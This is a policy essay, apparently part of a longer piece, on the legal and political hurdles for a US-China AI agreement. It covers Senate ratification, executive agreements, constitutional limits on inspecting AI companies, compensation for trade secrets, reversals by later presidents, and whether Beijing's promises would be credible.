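A president can sign an AI agreement with China, but the signature alone would not force Anthropic or OpenAI to obey it. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so any AI treaty would need votes from both parties. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, four years after the United States had signed it. Two years later it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

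An executive agreement would be quicker than a treaty, because the president can conclude one without the Senate. But a 1961 law bars the government from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant" way except through a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would dispute whether a cap on AI training did that, since the same models have commercial and military uses. Congress could settle the question by approving the agreement with simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers.

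Compulsory inspections need a basis in domestic law, so Congress would probably have to act. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace if its owner refused, although such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. A few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, are exempt from the warrant requirement. The Court said in 2015 that it had recognised only four such industries, so it would be unlikely to add AI companies.

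Warrants suit occasional visits better than the permanent presence of inspectors that the MIRI draft requires. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear power stations, each of which has two resident government inspectors, and to slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without one. Congress could likewise require companies to accept inspectors as a condition of a licence to run large AI data centres. But the inspectors at power stations and slaughterhouses are American officials, and a court might well treat a Chinese inspector differently, particularly if the company had never agreed to a licence.

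The American government might also have to compensate AI companies. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has held that this can cover trade secrets. If a Chinese inspector passed on a training method worth billions of dollars, the company could sue the American government. The research ban is legally the weakest part of the draft, because it would restrict what scientists could publish. The United States does restrict publication of nuclear weapons research, but Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech.

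Much of this could be avoided if companies consented to inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI already admit outside evaluators, and the government could offer contracts or faster permits to companies that admitted treaty inspectors. But a single company's refusal would spoil the arrangement, because China would want to inspect that company most.

A new president could also undo the deal. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without the Senate's approval, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. AI policy has changed even faster. The Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce them. A November 2026 rule formally removed most of them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A treaty would be only somewhat safer, since presidents have also withdrawn from ratified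 treaties.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Chinese officials expect an agreement to end with it, they will be reluctant to give up anything they could not quickly rebuild. An act of Congress would help, because a later president could not repeal it alone. The agreement could also require a year's notice of withdrawal and keep inspectors in place during that year, so neither side could start racing unobserved.

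### Could Beijing deliver its own?

China's leaders would have much less trouble making companies comply. The national legislature does not reject treaties that the Party leadership wants, and no court would stop officials from entering Alibaba's offices. In November 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was to start. The following April they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Companies that saw this would probably not ignore a training limit that Xi had personally agreed to.

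The same authority makes Chinese promises harder to believe. If the Party secretly told a company to exceed the limit, the company could not challenge the order in an independent court, and its employees could not safely tell a newspaper. Chinese law also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An American company under similar pressure from its government could sue or leak, though classified contracts would make both difficult. American inspectors in China would therefore have to look for violations by the government as well as by companies. Chinese inspectors in the United States might get some help from American journalists and courts.

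The Chinese officials who negotiate an agreement may not know about every secret programme. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and the foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it. Some American officials suspected that the military had not told the diplomats. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the ministries that have handled the AI talks. For a promise about military AI projects to be credible, Xi would have to make it as the commission's chairman and order the armed forces to admit inspectors. Trump would have to give the Pentagon a matching order.
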